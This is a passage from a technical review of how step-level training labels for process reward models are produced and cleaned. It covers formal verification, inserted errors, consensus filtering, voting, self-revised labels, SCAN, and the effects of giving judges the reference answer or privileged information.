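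In best-of-8 selection, uPRM averaged 60.1%, and the same model trained on the human labels averaged 60.0%. This is weak evidence that the labels are equally good, because all nine supervised PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The method is fundamentally limited by what the model knows. If a trace contains a misconception that the model also has, all the model's probabilities can reflect the same mistake, and there is no known answer $a^*$ to check them against.

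### Formal verification

A theorem prover can label steps without having to estimate whether they are correct. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FoVer, in which small language models write solutions in a formal language. Z3 then checks each step of the logic puzzles, and Isabelle checks each step of the mathematical proofs.

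To test a logical step, the program combines the step's premises with the negation of its conclusion. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the combination, the step is valid. For example, $B$ follows from "$A$ implies $B$" and "$A$", because $B$ can't be false if both premises are true. But $C$ doesn't follow from "$A$ implies $B$" and "$B$", because $C$ could be false while both are true. The result doesn't depend on the final answer or on errors elsewhere in the trace.

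The dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues trained two PRMs on it and tested them on ordinary mathematical prose in *ProcessBench*. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These percentages aren't comparable with F1, but they show that exact labels from formal tasks can help with informal ones. The gains in best-of-7 selection were smaller, averaging 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points over four math benchmarks.

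The labels are exact only for what the formal language expresses. If someone translated step 3 of the marble trace as $16/64 = 1/4$, the prover would accept it, because the equation is true and the invalid method appears only in the English sentence. FoVer avoids this problem by having models write formally from the start, but this restricts it to problems that the tools can handle, here logic puzzles and proofs at about the level of GSM8K. Training on formal labels can also make a PRM too strict. One of the two FoVer PRMs gave a score of only 0.68 to a step that harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

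Kamoi and colleagues object that labels from a stronger language model amount to "merely distilling" its abilities. The Qwen experiment partly supports this. Zhang and colleagues tested the 72B judge directly on *ProcessBench*, where it scored 61.2, while the student trained on its labels scored 46.5. But many developers want distillation. A student can also surpass its judge if the labels draw on another source. A 7B student scored 73.5 after consensus filtering, which keeps only the traces on which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agree.

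The reference answer is another such source for an answer-aware judge, so the judge's labels aren't pure distillation. When a trace reaches the right answer, however, the judge has little to rely on beyond its own ability, and the objection applies almost in full.

### Inserting a known error

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, create errors instead of finding them. They start from a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified and change one step $k$, for instance by altering its conclusion or applying its rule backwards. The prover then rewrites the rest of the chain to follow from the changed step. The result reads as a coherent argument with one original mistake, at step $k$. They then turn both versions into ordinary prose with the same names and background, so that the two differ mainly in their reasoning.

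An altered conclusion might be true for some other reason, so the method rejects an altered step if the prover can derive its conclusion from the steps before it. This check prevents correct conclusions from being labeled as errors, but it also removes errors like the one in the marble trace, where the result of the bad step does follow from 16/64. Such errors can enter the data only as what Chi and Wang call structural errors, such as a rule applied in the wrong direction. For these, the method checks the form of the inference instead of its conclusion.

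PRMs trained on this data became better at choosing among eight solutions to logic and general reasoning tasks. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The training transferred poorly to mathematics. On *ProcessBench*, the Llama model's F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, still below the F1 of every student in the Qwen comparison. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors that models make in free-form reasoning.

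Because the position of each error is certain, the same data can test judges. Chi and Wang gave five language models 100 traces of seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of the traces. The corresponding figures were 86.6% and 57.5% for GPT-5, and 63.2% and 10.3% for Kimi K2.5. In traces like these, every step after the error follows correctly from the steps before it, so a judge that relies on later steps looking wrong may miss the original mistake.

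## Filtering, voting on and correcting the labels

Developers can clean up step labels by discarding doubtful ones, by collecting several verdicts on each step and taking the majority, or by rewriting labels while the student trains. These methods all rely on disagreement between two sources of labels, between repeated verdicts, or between a label and the student's score. An error in a step goes undetected if it causes no disagreement, which is most likely when the trace still reaches the right answer.

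### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues compared the Monte Carlo labels for their 860,000 traces with the 72-billion-parameter judge's labels, and kept a trace only if both marked the first error in the same place or both marked no error. About 40% of the traces remained. A student trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000 traces, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. The filter reduces training time but not labelling work, because both sources have to label every trace before the labels can be compared.

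For a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million Monte Carlo samples down to 1.5 million. Before filtering, the choice between hard and soft labels hardly affected the student, but afterwards hard labels were clearly better. They think the noise had hidden the difference.

Agreement between two sources is good evidence that a label is right when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the judge misplaces the first error in 40% of traces and the Monte Carlo labels misplace it in 50%, independently. Suppose also that a misplaced error is equally likely to land on any of five other positions. Both sources are right in $0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$ of traces, and they agree on the same wrong position in $0.4 \times 0.5 / 5 = 4\%$. The filter keeps 34% of the traces, and only 12% of those have a wrong label.

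This reasoning fails for correct-answer error traces, because both sources tend to miss the error. Monte Carlo labelling marks every step of the marble trace as correct. If the judge does too, the filter keeps the trace with its false label. If the judge correctly faults the step that cancels the sixes, the two sources disagree and the filter discards the trace, so the only traces of this kind that remain are mislabelled.

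The physics verdicts from Yeadon and colleagues indicate the scale. If Monte Carlo labels had accepted all the right-answer traces, the filter would have kept the about 13.5 right-answer traces that contained errors but that the average judge passed when given the certified answer. It would have discarded the 10.5 traces with errors that the judge flagged, along with about 32 clean traces. The remaining right-answer traces would be no cleaner than if the developer had kept whatever the judge passed.

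A student can still learn about such errors from other traces. Zhang and colleagues released a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on filtered labels. On the *ProcessBench* traces that contain an error but reach the correct answer, it located the first error in 53.9%, averaged over the benchmark's four parts, compared with 38.2% for their student trained on human labels. It presumably learned to recognise similar mistakes from traces where they led to a wrong answer. It also had over five times as many training samples, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement.

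The judge in this experiment did not see the reference answer $a^*$. A judge that did would share a source of error with the Monte Carlo labels, because a wrong $a^*$ would cause errors in both. Agreement between them would then be weaker evidence that a label is correct than it was for the Qwen team.

### Voting over repeated verdicts

A developer with only one judge can run it many times and take the majority verdict on each step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this could replace the reference answer. An earlier version of the paper called the method SPARK.

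They took 8,000 math problems and had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each. Qwen3-32B then checked the solutions, writing an explanation and a verdict for every step. The researchers built six sets of labels in this way, each with about 63,000 examples:

- A single verification used one answer-blind check of each solution.
- A reference-guided verification used one check by a judge that could see the correct answer.
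- For a meta-critique, the judge checked the solution without the answer, criticised its own check and merged the two.
- An outcome vote ran 16 answer-blind checks, took the majority verdict on the whole solution and picked a random check that agreed with it.
- A hybrid applied a meta-critique to the check chosen by the outcome vote.
- A step vote ran 16 answer-blind checks, took the majority on each step and picked a random check that matched the majority on every step.

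The students, all trained from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, learned either to write the verdicts alone or to write a rationale before each verdict. These are their average F1 scores on *ProcessBench*:

| Labels | Judge sees the answer | Verdicts only | With rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verification | No | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | No | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Reference-guided | Yes | 66.4 | 63.2 |
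| Outcome vote | No | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Hybrid | No | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | No | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The step vote beat the reference-guided labels by 1.1 points for one kind of student and 2.5 for the other. These margins are small, but they are unlikely to be due to chance, because the vote scored higher on all four parts of the benchmark for both kinds of student.

However, the vote used 16 times as many verifications. With one verification each, the answer-aware judge produced better labels, by 2.5 and 3.4 points. Rahman and colleagues didn't test a vote among answer-aware verifications, so their results can't show whether the answer would still help, or start to hurt, once voting had removed the random mistakes. They do show that a developer can make up for missing reference answers with more computation. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the step vote also raised the student's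 score, from 61.8 to 65.1, not far below the 66.4 that the 32-billion-parameter judge had achieved with the answer.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, meaning that a judge that sees the answer passes flawed steps when the outcome is right and faults sound steps when it is wrong. This is plausible, because the physics experiments found both effects. But the scores alone aren't enough to establish it, since 16 verifications would be expected to beat one even without anchoring. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the synthetic labels. Their labels agreed with the voted labels on 89% of the steps and with single verifications on 76%. Reporting agreement for the reference-guided labels as well, split by outcome, would have tested the anchoring explanation directly.

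### Which mistakes a vote removes

Voting works well against the early and late flags that spoil many step labels. The example in the judge's prompt marks every step that inherits an error as incorrect. If all the verifications follow it, a step gets a majority of "incorrect" verdicts once more than half of them have placed the first error at or before that step. The vote therefore puts the first error at roughly the median of the individual positions. Suppose four of five verifications place the first error at steps 3, 4, 4 and 8, and the fifth finds no error. The vote puts it at step 4, and the late flag and the miss don't affect the result.

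To see how much voting could help in general, suppose that each verification gets a given step wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of $N$ is wrong is then

$$\sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

As $N$ grows, this goes to 0 if $p$ is below one half and to 1 if $p$ is above it. Single verifications by Rahman and colleagues' judge differed from the human labels on 24% of steps. If these differences had all been independent errors, equally likely on every step, a majority vote of 16 would have been wrong on only about 1% of steps. The voted labels differed from the human labels on 11%. Some of that gap may come from the annotators' mistakes, but much of it probably comes from steps that the judge tends to get wrong every time.

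Traces that reach the correct answer despite an error probably contain many such steps. If each of these traces had the average miss rate from the physics experiment, a majority vote over 15 judgments would lower the blind judge's miss rate from 48% to 44% and raise the answer-aware judge's from 56% to 68%. In practice the miss rate varies between traces, and a judge may always catch one error and always miss another, in which case voting changes nothing.

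Using several different models helps only if their biases differ. When Yeadon and colleagues swapped the certified answers, all seven judges shifted in the same direction, whichever way the swap went. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports a related pattern among models that check the arguments of tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. Judges of every type and size accepted a correct value less often when it wasn't visible in their input. Deriving a reference value from the full history before the judge saw the candidate improved the scores of all six judges. But the researchers warn that a reference naming one value can lead a judge to reject another correct value.

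*DC-W2S* (2026), which deals with reasoning about biology, uses agreement among several weak judges to estimate how reliable each label is. The judges label each step 0 or 1, and the reliability score is 1 minus the variance of their labels, so it ranges from 0.75 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. A second measure is whether the judges also agree about similar steps. Both measures can identify labels that the judges find doubtful, but if all the judges make the same mistake throughout a group of similar steps, the wrong labels get the highest possible rating.

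A check from outside the panel can catch a unanimous mistake. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the most common answer from a model's repeated attempts at a problem and tries to verify it with the proof checker Lean. If Lean verifies the answer, the attempts that gave it earn a positive reward. This protects against a popular wrong answer but not against bad reasoning that reaches the right one. In the marble problem, Lean would confirm 1/4, and every attempt that reached it by cancelling the sixes would also earn the reward.

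### Removing credit for repaired steps

Other methods change individual labels instead of choosing among them. Xie and colleagues start from Monte Carlo labels, and their first correction looks for wrong steps that pass only because the completer repairs them later. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, a judge decides whether any later step explicitly revises or rejects step $t$. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. With $R_j(t) = 1$ when continuation $j$ repairs step $t$, the corrected hard label is

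$$c_t = \max_j \; \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]\,\big(1 - R_j(t)\big).$$

Suppose step 2 of a trace gives 64 divided by 16 as 3, and the only successful continuation begins by correcting this to 4. The ordinary label for step 2 is 1, and the corrected label is 0.

Li and colleagues point to the same kind of label. When a step passes because very few of its continuations succeed, those successes often come from accidents such as a later self-correction, and the step affects training much as a flipped label does. Raising the pass threshold made the Qwen team's students worse, but looking for an actual repair is more selective.

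The correction can't help with the marble trace, because no continuation needs to revise step 3 to reach 1/4. It also misses continuations that ignore a bad step without saying so and solve the problem afresh. The labels improved only modestly when measured against the human labels in PRM800K. With the completer and judge used for the training data, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.3%. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter student's F1 on *ProcessBench* rose from 30.4 to 44.3.

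### Letting the student revise the labels

The second correction, noise-aware iterative training, uses the student itself. Xie and colleagues train a student on the corrected labels, have it score every step in the training set, and compare its score $r_t$ with the current label $c_t$. Given a threshold $\delta$, the new label is

$$c_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - c_t| > \delta, \\ c_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

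They then trained the next student on the new labels. They did this three times, with $\delta$ set to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first round, a step's label of 1 becomes 0.2 if the student scores the step at 0.2, but stays at 1 if the student scores it at 0.8.

This raised the F1 from 44.3 to 57.4, using 128,000 traces. The share of the gain due to each correction is approximate, because the accuracies reported for the middle student imply an F1 of about 47.

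The justification for the rule is that few labels are still wrong after the first correction, so a strong disagreement more likely comes from a bad label than a bad score. But in the setup used for training, about 31% of labels still disagreed with the human ones. The rule can work only if the student makes fewer mistakes than that or makes them on different steps.

A group of steps that look alike to the student shows how the rule affects a systematic error. If the student has learned their labels perfectly, its score for each step equals the share of positive labels in the group. The table shows the first round, with $\delta = 0.3$.

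| Share of positive labels | A label of 0 becomes | A label of 1 becomes | New average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 56% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 |

The rule acts as a vote among similar steps and moves a clear majority closer to unanimity. If all the steps in the table are wrong, it repairs the labels in the first row, leaves those in the second as misleading as before, and makes those in the third worse. The physics results suggest a share of 56% for an answer-aware judge when an error never affects the final answer. Monte Carlo labels would be worse for steps like the one that cancels the sixes, because nearly all the labels would be positive and the student would learn to predict the same.

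The student's influence also grows from round to round. After each update, every label lies within $\delta$ of the score that the student has just given. The last student therefore trains on targets within 0.1 of its predecessor's scores, and the original labels can shift a target only within that range. If the earlier students all made the same error, the last one is trained to repeat it.

In the experiment, the benefits clearly outweighed this danger. Scores on *ProcessBench*, which has human labels, improved in every round, which wouldn't have happened if the student had merely confirmed its own mistakes. An average score could still hide a loss on correct-answer error traces, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark's erroneous traces.

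### SCAN

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also cleans up Monte Carlo labels, but it uses the completer's ability to solve the problem as a guide to which labels to trust. It defines the completer's self-confidence on a problem, $SC$, as the share of its attempts that reach the reference answer. Despite the name, $SC$ measures how often the completer succeeds, not how sure it is.

To find the labelling errors, they labelled the traces in *ProcessBench* with four completers and compared the results with the human labels. When self-confidence was low, the completers often marked the first error too early, because they failed even from a correct prefix. When it was high, the labels were more reliable overall, but a strong completer often recovered from the real error and flagged a later step. Most of these late flags were close to the real error.

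The method for producing labels follows from these findings:

1. A model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, which also gives its self-confidence.
2. Problems with low self-confidence are dropped.
3. Solutions with the right answer go into the training set with every step marked correct.
4. Solutions with a wrong answer get Monte Carlo labels from eight continuations per step, up to the first step from which none succeeds.

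The last few labels before that step are the least trustworthy, so SCAN softens them. Let $Q_t$ be the share of continuations from step $t$ that succeed, and $e$ the first step where $Q_t = 0$. The label is

$$c_t = \begin{cases} \min\left(\dfrac{Q_t}{SC},\, 1\right) & \text{if } e - t \le d, \\[2ex] \mathbb{1}[Q_t > 0] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $d = 2$ in the main experiments. Dividing by $SC$ allows for the completer's limits. If it solves a problem only 80% of the time from scratch, a success rate of 80% after a step is no evidence against the step.

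Here is an example with $SC = 0.8$ and $e = 6$:

| Step | Successful continuations | Ordinary hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the real error is in step 5, the ordinary label is wrong, while SCAN's softened label is closer to 0 than to 1, which reduces the harm from flagging the error late. But if step 5 is correct and leads to a difficult part of the problem, SCAN underrates it.

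Trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.8 on *ProcessBench*, about the same as the Qwen team's student trained on human labels. Adding samples from two more models raised the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 39.2 points, but they measure it from the 19.9 scored by the untrained base model acting as a judge. An experiment that combined Monte Carlo labels with those of a strong judge, QwQ-32B, gives a better measure of the denoising. With 100,000 samples in each case, the student scored 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with SCAN's, so cleaner inputs also help consensus filtering.

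They also measured noise directly on *ProcessBench*, where the share of bad labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen one. Part of such a reduction comes from leaving out hard problems, which may hurt the student. The student that scored 59.1 passed only 47.8% of the sound traces in OlympiadBench, while the student trained on human labels passed 87.3%.

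SCAN is less likely than noise-aware training to confirm a model's own mistakes, because self-confidence depends on the reference answer. If a model always makes the same mistake on a problem, it gets a low score and SCAN drops the problem. This should also exclude many problems with a faulty answer key, since sound solutions won't match the key. The protection seems incomplete, however. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic math problems, their students got worse, and they suspect that many of the problems were unsolvable or had wrong answers.

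SCAN does not correct the labels of traces that reach the right answer. It would label all four marble steps as correct without checking them. Ding and colleagues chose this to save computation and because they found few errors in such traces when self-confidence was high. They acknowledge that any errors there go undetected.

### Comparing verdicts with and without the answer

Before labeling a full dataset, a developer can measure how much the reference answer distorts a judge's labels. The judge labels a sample of traces both with and without the answer, and should do so several times each way because verdicts also vary at random. People then read the traces that reach the right answer but get different verdicts under the two conditions, especially those the judge flagged without the answer and passed with it. Traces that reach a wrong answer need less attention because seeing the reference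 answer mostly helps the judge there.

At the withdrawal rates that Yeadon and colleagues measured on physics data, after allowing for random changes, seeing the answer would remove about 18 of the average blind judge's 45 false alarms and 2 or 3 of its 12 or 13 correct flags on right-answer traces. Someone who read the roughly 21 traces that lost their flags would find that the answer had improved the label in about nine out of ten.

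A different judge or easier problems could give a very different ratio, which is why it is worth measuring. If most of the withdrawn flags were false alarms, the developer can keep the answer-aware labels. If many were correct, it makes sense to use the answer only for wrong-answer traces and to label the others by a vote of answer-blind verifications. None of the experiments above tested this combination.

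Comparing verdicts can't reveal errors that the judge misses both times. To estimate how many there are, people also need to read a random sample of the traces that reached the right answer and passed under both conditions.

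## Training a student that does not see the answer

A teacher judge sees the reference answer $a^*$ and often the whole trace, but the student usually has to score each step from the problem and the steps so far. Suppose two traces for the marble problem both begin "The chance is 16/64" and "64 divided by 16 is 3, so the chance is 1/3". The first trace later corrects the division, and the second ends in 1/3. A judge that accepts steps whose mistakes are later corrected labels step 2 as 1 in the first trace and 0 in the second, so the student gets both labels for the same input.

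### The student learns the average label

As before, $u$ is what the student sees. Let $m(u)$ be the share of positive labels among the training examples that look like $u$. If the student gives all these examples the score $r$, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(r) = -m\log r - (1-m)\log(1-r), \qquad L'(r) = -\frac{m}{r} + \frac{1-m}{1-r}.$$

The derivative is zero only at $r = m$, where the loss is lowest. With enough data and capacity, the student's score therefore approaches the average label. If the two marble traces are equally common, step 2 ends up with a score of 0.5, although the step is false in both.

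Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a general version for teachers that output probabilities. Let $h$ stand for what only the teacher sees, here the reference answer and the later steps. The best student matches the teacher's average over $h$, and the gap that remains between them is

$$I(c\,;h \mid u),$$

the information that the teacher's label $c$ carries about $h$ beyond what $u$ already reveals. If a teacher passes a step with probability 0.9 when the trace ends well and 0.1 when it ends badly, and the two endings are equally common, the student settles at 0.5 and the gap is 0.53 bits. More training can't reduce it.

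The same expression shows that the mismatch is harmless when the labels depend only on $u$. This would happen if a judge used $a^*$ to catch mistakes in its own working and then reported validity perfectly. The gap would be zero, and the student would lose nothing by not seeing the answer. The mismatch causes problems when labels change with the answer or the ending while the steps up to that point stay the same.

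A problem determines its answer, so a student with unlimited computing power could derive $a^*$ without being shown it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) still treats the teacher's extra information as uncertain, because a real student can't derive it reliably. How much information is hidden from the student therefore depends on how good the student is at mathematics.

### Part verifier, part value model

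A simple model shows what the average label contains when the judge leans on the outcome. The model is our own simplification and not a published result. Let $v_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is valid, and let $o$ be 1 if the trace ends correctly. With probability $1-k$ the teacher reports $v_t$, and with probability $k$ it copies $o$, whatever the step or the outcome. Averaging over everything the student can't see gives

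$$P(c_t = 1 \mid u) = (1-k)\,P(v_t = 1 \mid u) + k\,P(o = 1 \mid u) = (1-k)\,q(u) + k\,V(u).$$

Here $q(u)$ is the probability that the step is valid and $V(u)$ is its value, the probability of a correct ending. The student becomes a blend of a verifier and a value model, and $k$ is the weight on the value model. These are the scores for $k = 0.3$ when the student can tell whether the step is valid:

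| Step | Chance of a correct ending | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Invalid | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Valid | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Valid | 0.05 | 0.715 |

The first two steps are both invalid, but the one that usually leads to a correct final answer scores 18 times higher. A threshold of 0.5 still classifies all four steps correctly, as it does for any $k$ below one half, because invalid steps score at most $k$ and valid steps score at least $1-k$.

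That guarantee fails for steps the student is unsure about. Suppose one step has a 60% chance of being valid and a 10% chance of ending well, and another has a 40% chance of being valid and a 90% chance of ending well. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the student scores the step that is more likely to be wrong higher. With $k = 0.3$, this happens whenever the difference in the chance of ending well is more than $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ times the difference in the chance of being valid.

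Like the value term, the student's scores depend on the solvers that wrote the training traces. If those solvers always cancelled shared digits, a correct first step of 12/24 would score only 0.7. The student would still mark that step down when it later checked a better solver.

The closest thing to a measurement of $k$ in practice is the false-certificate experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, in which judges dropped 55% of their exact blind findings once the prompt certified the trace's wrong conclusion. In the model, this corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.55, which is enough to lift an invalid step above the threshold if it always leads to the correct final answer. But 0.55 is probably too high for most training data, because some of those verdicts might have changed if the judges had simply been run again, and a judge has more reason to defer on very hard physics than on school mathematics.

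The model also overstates the judge's accuracy by assuming that it is always right when it isn't copying. Real judges miss errors and flag sound steps for reasons unrelated to the answer, and the student averages those mistakes too.

To check a trained student for the value term, a developer could take steps that people have marked invalid, estimate each step's value from many continuations, and plot the student's score against that value. Under the model, the slope is $k$. A positive slope wouldn't prove that the judge copied outcomes, because subtle errors may be both harder to see and less likely to make the final answer wrong.

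### Distillation with privileged information

Vladimir Vapnik and co-workers have studied learners whose teacher has extra information since 2009. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, illustrate the idea with cancer diagnosis. Each training example consists of an image of a biopsy $x$, an oncologist's report on it $x^\star$, and a label $y$ for cancerous or healthy. The finished classifier will see only images. Their method, generalized distillation, has three steps:

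1. Train a teacher to predict $y$ from the privileged description $x^\star$.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities $s$ for every training example.
3. Train a student on $x$ alone, with the loss $(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y, r) + \lambda\,\ell(s, r)$.

In the loss, $r$ is the student's prediction, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, and the imitation parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the student copies the teacher instead of the true labels. Privileged information can speed up learning so that error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. At the faster rate, a learner needs about 1,000 examples to get as far as it would with a million at the slower rate. According to Lopez-Paz and colleagues, the teacher helps if it is simple, approximates the truth well, and gives the student targets that are quicker to learn from than raw labels.

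In the PRM pipeline, $x$ is the problem with the steps so far, and $x^\star$ adds the answer and the rest of the trace. There is no $y$, because nobody knows which steps are correct. This forces $\lambda = 1$, so the student only imitates the teacher and has no true labels to correct it when the teacher is wrong. Adding even a modest set of human step labels would restore the loss term for $y$.

A more informative $x^\star$ doesn't always make a better student. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (2022) studies systems that rank products for shoppers. The best predictor of a purchase is whether the customer has put the item in the cart, which the system can't know when it ranks the products. A teacher that saw this feature predicted purchases very well but did not produce the best student. In the paper's analysis, more predictive features reduce the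 unexplained variation in the targets, but beyond some point they also make the student's estimates less stable. A reference answer is similar to the cart feature because it nearly determines the outcome of a finished trace.

*PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case. A student writes strings of $T$ random bits, and a checker accepts a string only if all its bits are equal, so with $T = 10$ the student succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's training string and writes that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student can't predict that bit from the earlier ones. Given only those earlier bits, the teacher's choice is on average equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the student learns nothing from the teacher.

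Recent work on language models mostly studies on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both student and teacher. The student writes a solution, and the teacher reads a reference solution and gives next-word probabilities for the student to match. Hossain and colleagues cut off solutions written by the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and let the model continue them with and without help.

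| The model also sees | Correct endings, from solutions that had failed | Correct endings, from solutions that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 95% |
| The final answer | 61% | 98% |
| The reference solution | 77% | 99% |

As with the physics judges, the extra information helped almost only when the answer was wrong. On those failed attempts, the reference solution improved a 4-billion-parameter model's result by only 17 points, down from 40, which fits the idea that a model that is better at math can already work out more of what the reference shows.

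Their remedy is to distill only on solutions whose final answer is correct, where the teacher and the student nearly agree. This improved models of three sizes by 3.2 to 3.8 points on competition problems, while the gain from the standard method fell to 0.14 points at 8 billion parameters. The same remedy would be a mistake for a PRM because it would remove the wrong-answer traces, which supply most of the negative labels, and keep the correct-answer traces, where judges miss the most errors.

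*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the bare final answer the riskiest thing to give a teacher, because the student can't reconstruct it and the teacher has nothing left to work out. A step judge is in a better position when the trace ends in a wrong answer, because it still has to find the error.

*DAPD* (2026) tested whether the mismatch itself causes the damage by keeping the teacher unchanged and giving the student a full solution as well. The unfounded confidence seen in ordinary training shrank and performance held up, so the paper attributes the damage more to the difference in information than to the teacher's quality. PRM developers can sometimes close the gap in the same way. In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the student could read $a^*$ whenever it scores a step. It would then not need to average over answers it cannot see,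 but it would copy more exactly any habit the judge has of deferring to the known answer.

### Students that write a rationale

A student trained to write the judge's explanations can mention an answer it doesn't have, unlike a student that outputs only a score. If the judge wrote "the result should be 1/4, so the division in step 2 is wrong", the student learns to produce such sentences for problems whose answers it isn't given, and it may invent an answer.

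Models trained by self-distillation can refer to a solution they haven't been given. In an example from *Self-Distilled RLVR*, a model working alone on a statistics problem writes that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation" and starts to re-examine its work. Such mentions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then declined. *Self-Distilled RLVR* explains this by splitting each update into two parts. One part moves the student towards the average teacher and shrinks as the student approaches it. The other depends on the particular reference solution. It averages to zero but doesn't shrink, and it can gradually teach the model to associate training problems with their solutions. A PRM that makes several passes over eight traces of the same problem could memorise answers in the same way, and only a test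 on new problems would reveal it.

Teachers that know the answer also tend to write bad explanations. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher the answers to problems it had failed to solve, and some of its solutions amounted to "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36". To filter these out, they divide how surprising each step is by how uncertain the teacher remains about the answer after it. An ordinary step with a perplexity (a measure of surprise) of 2 and an answer uncertainty of 3 gets a ratio of about 0.7, while an abrupt jump with values of 6 and 0.1 gets 60. They then discard the solutions with the highest peak ratios, for example the top 20%. The filter probably removes some good solutions too, because a true insight would produce a similarly high ratio.

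They still consider the answers worth giving. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, failed all 64 attempts at about 13% of hard competition problems, and without hints the student would never see those problems solved. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports a benefit from privileged text. It trains a reward model to write its own grading criteria, and to bring them closer to what it would write if it could see reference criteria. Removing this second part of the training lowered performance. Grading criteria are easier to work out from the task than a final answer is, which may be why the student could use them.

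The direct evidence on step labels comes from Rahman and colleagues, who trained both kinds of student on the same verdicts. Writing rationales lowered the *ProcessBench* F1 score by 3.2 points when the judge had seen the answer, by 4.1 when a single judge had not, and by 1.8 after a step vote. If invented answers were the main problem, the loss should have been largest when the judge had seen the answer, but it was larger with the single judge that had not. F1 measures only the verdicts, however, so it would not detect a rationale that cites a made-up answer. These students also read the whole solution, including its conclusion, so they lack only confirmation that the conclusion is right.

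Imitation may be a poor way to teach explanations. The StepWiser judge and TIPS both gained a lot from written reasoning, but they learned through reinforcement learning, which lets a model find reasoning it can carry out. Rationales also helped when Rahman and colleagues used their step-vote students as the reward for a problem-solving model. That model's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 41.1% using the student with rationales and 34.0% using the student without them.

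The teacher should write a critique before it scores the steps. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai et al., 2026) measured how putting a reference solution in a model's prompt changed the probabilities of the words in a wrong solution. The probabilities hardly changed at the errors, and they didn't reliably separate right solutions from wrong ones to the same problem. When models instead wrote a critique using the same reference, GPT-5.2 located a real error to within five sentences in 57% to 67% of the solutions, and the small Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20%. With GPT-5.2's critique in the prompt, the word probabilities did drop at the errors. These models weren't trained to score steps, so the result doesn't apply to PRMs themselves, but it suggests that a judge asked only for scores would waste much of the information in the reference.

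### Label-blind distillation

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, avoid the mismatch by restricting the teacher. They train two small models, one that writes grading criteria for an instruction and one that grades a response against them. Their data consist of instructions with two responses, of which people or other models preferred one. In what they call label-blind distillation, the teacher writes criteria from the instruction alone and then grades each response separately, without knowing which is the preferred one. The label comes in only at the end. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the teacher's scores for the preferred and the other response, the example survives when the output is well formed and

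$$S^+ > S^-.$$

The teacher sees only the inputs its students will have, so its reasoning can't be written to justify a verdict it already knows. Of 41,388 examples, 30,310 (73.2%) passed. About three quarters of the rejected examples had the preference reversed, and most of the rest were ties.

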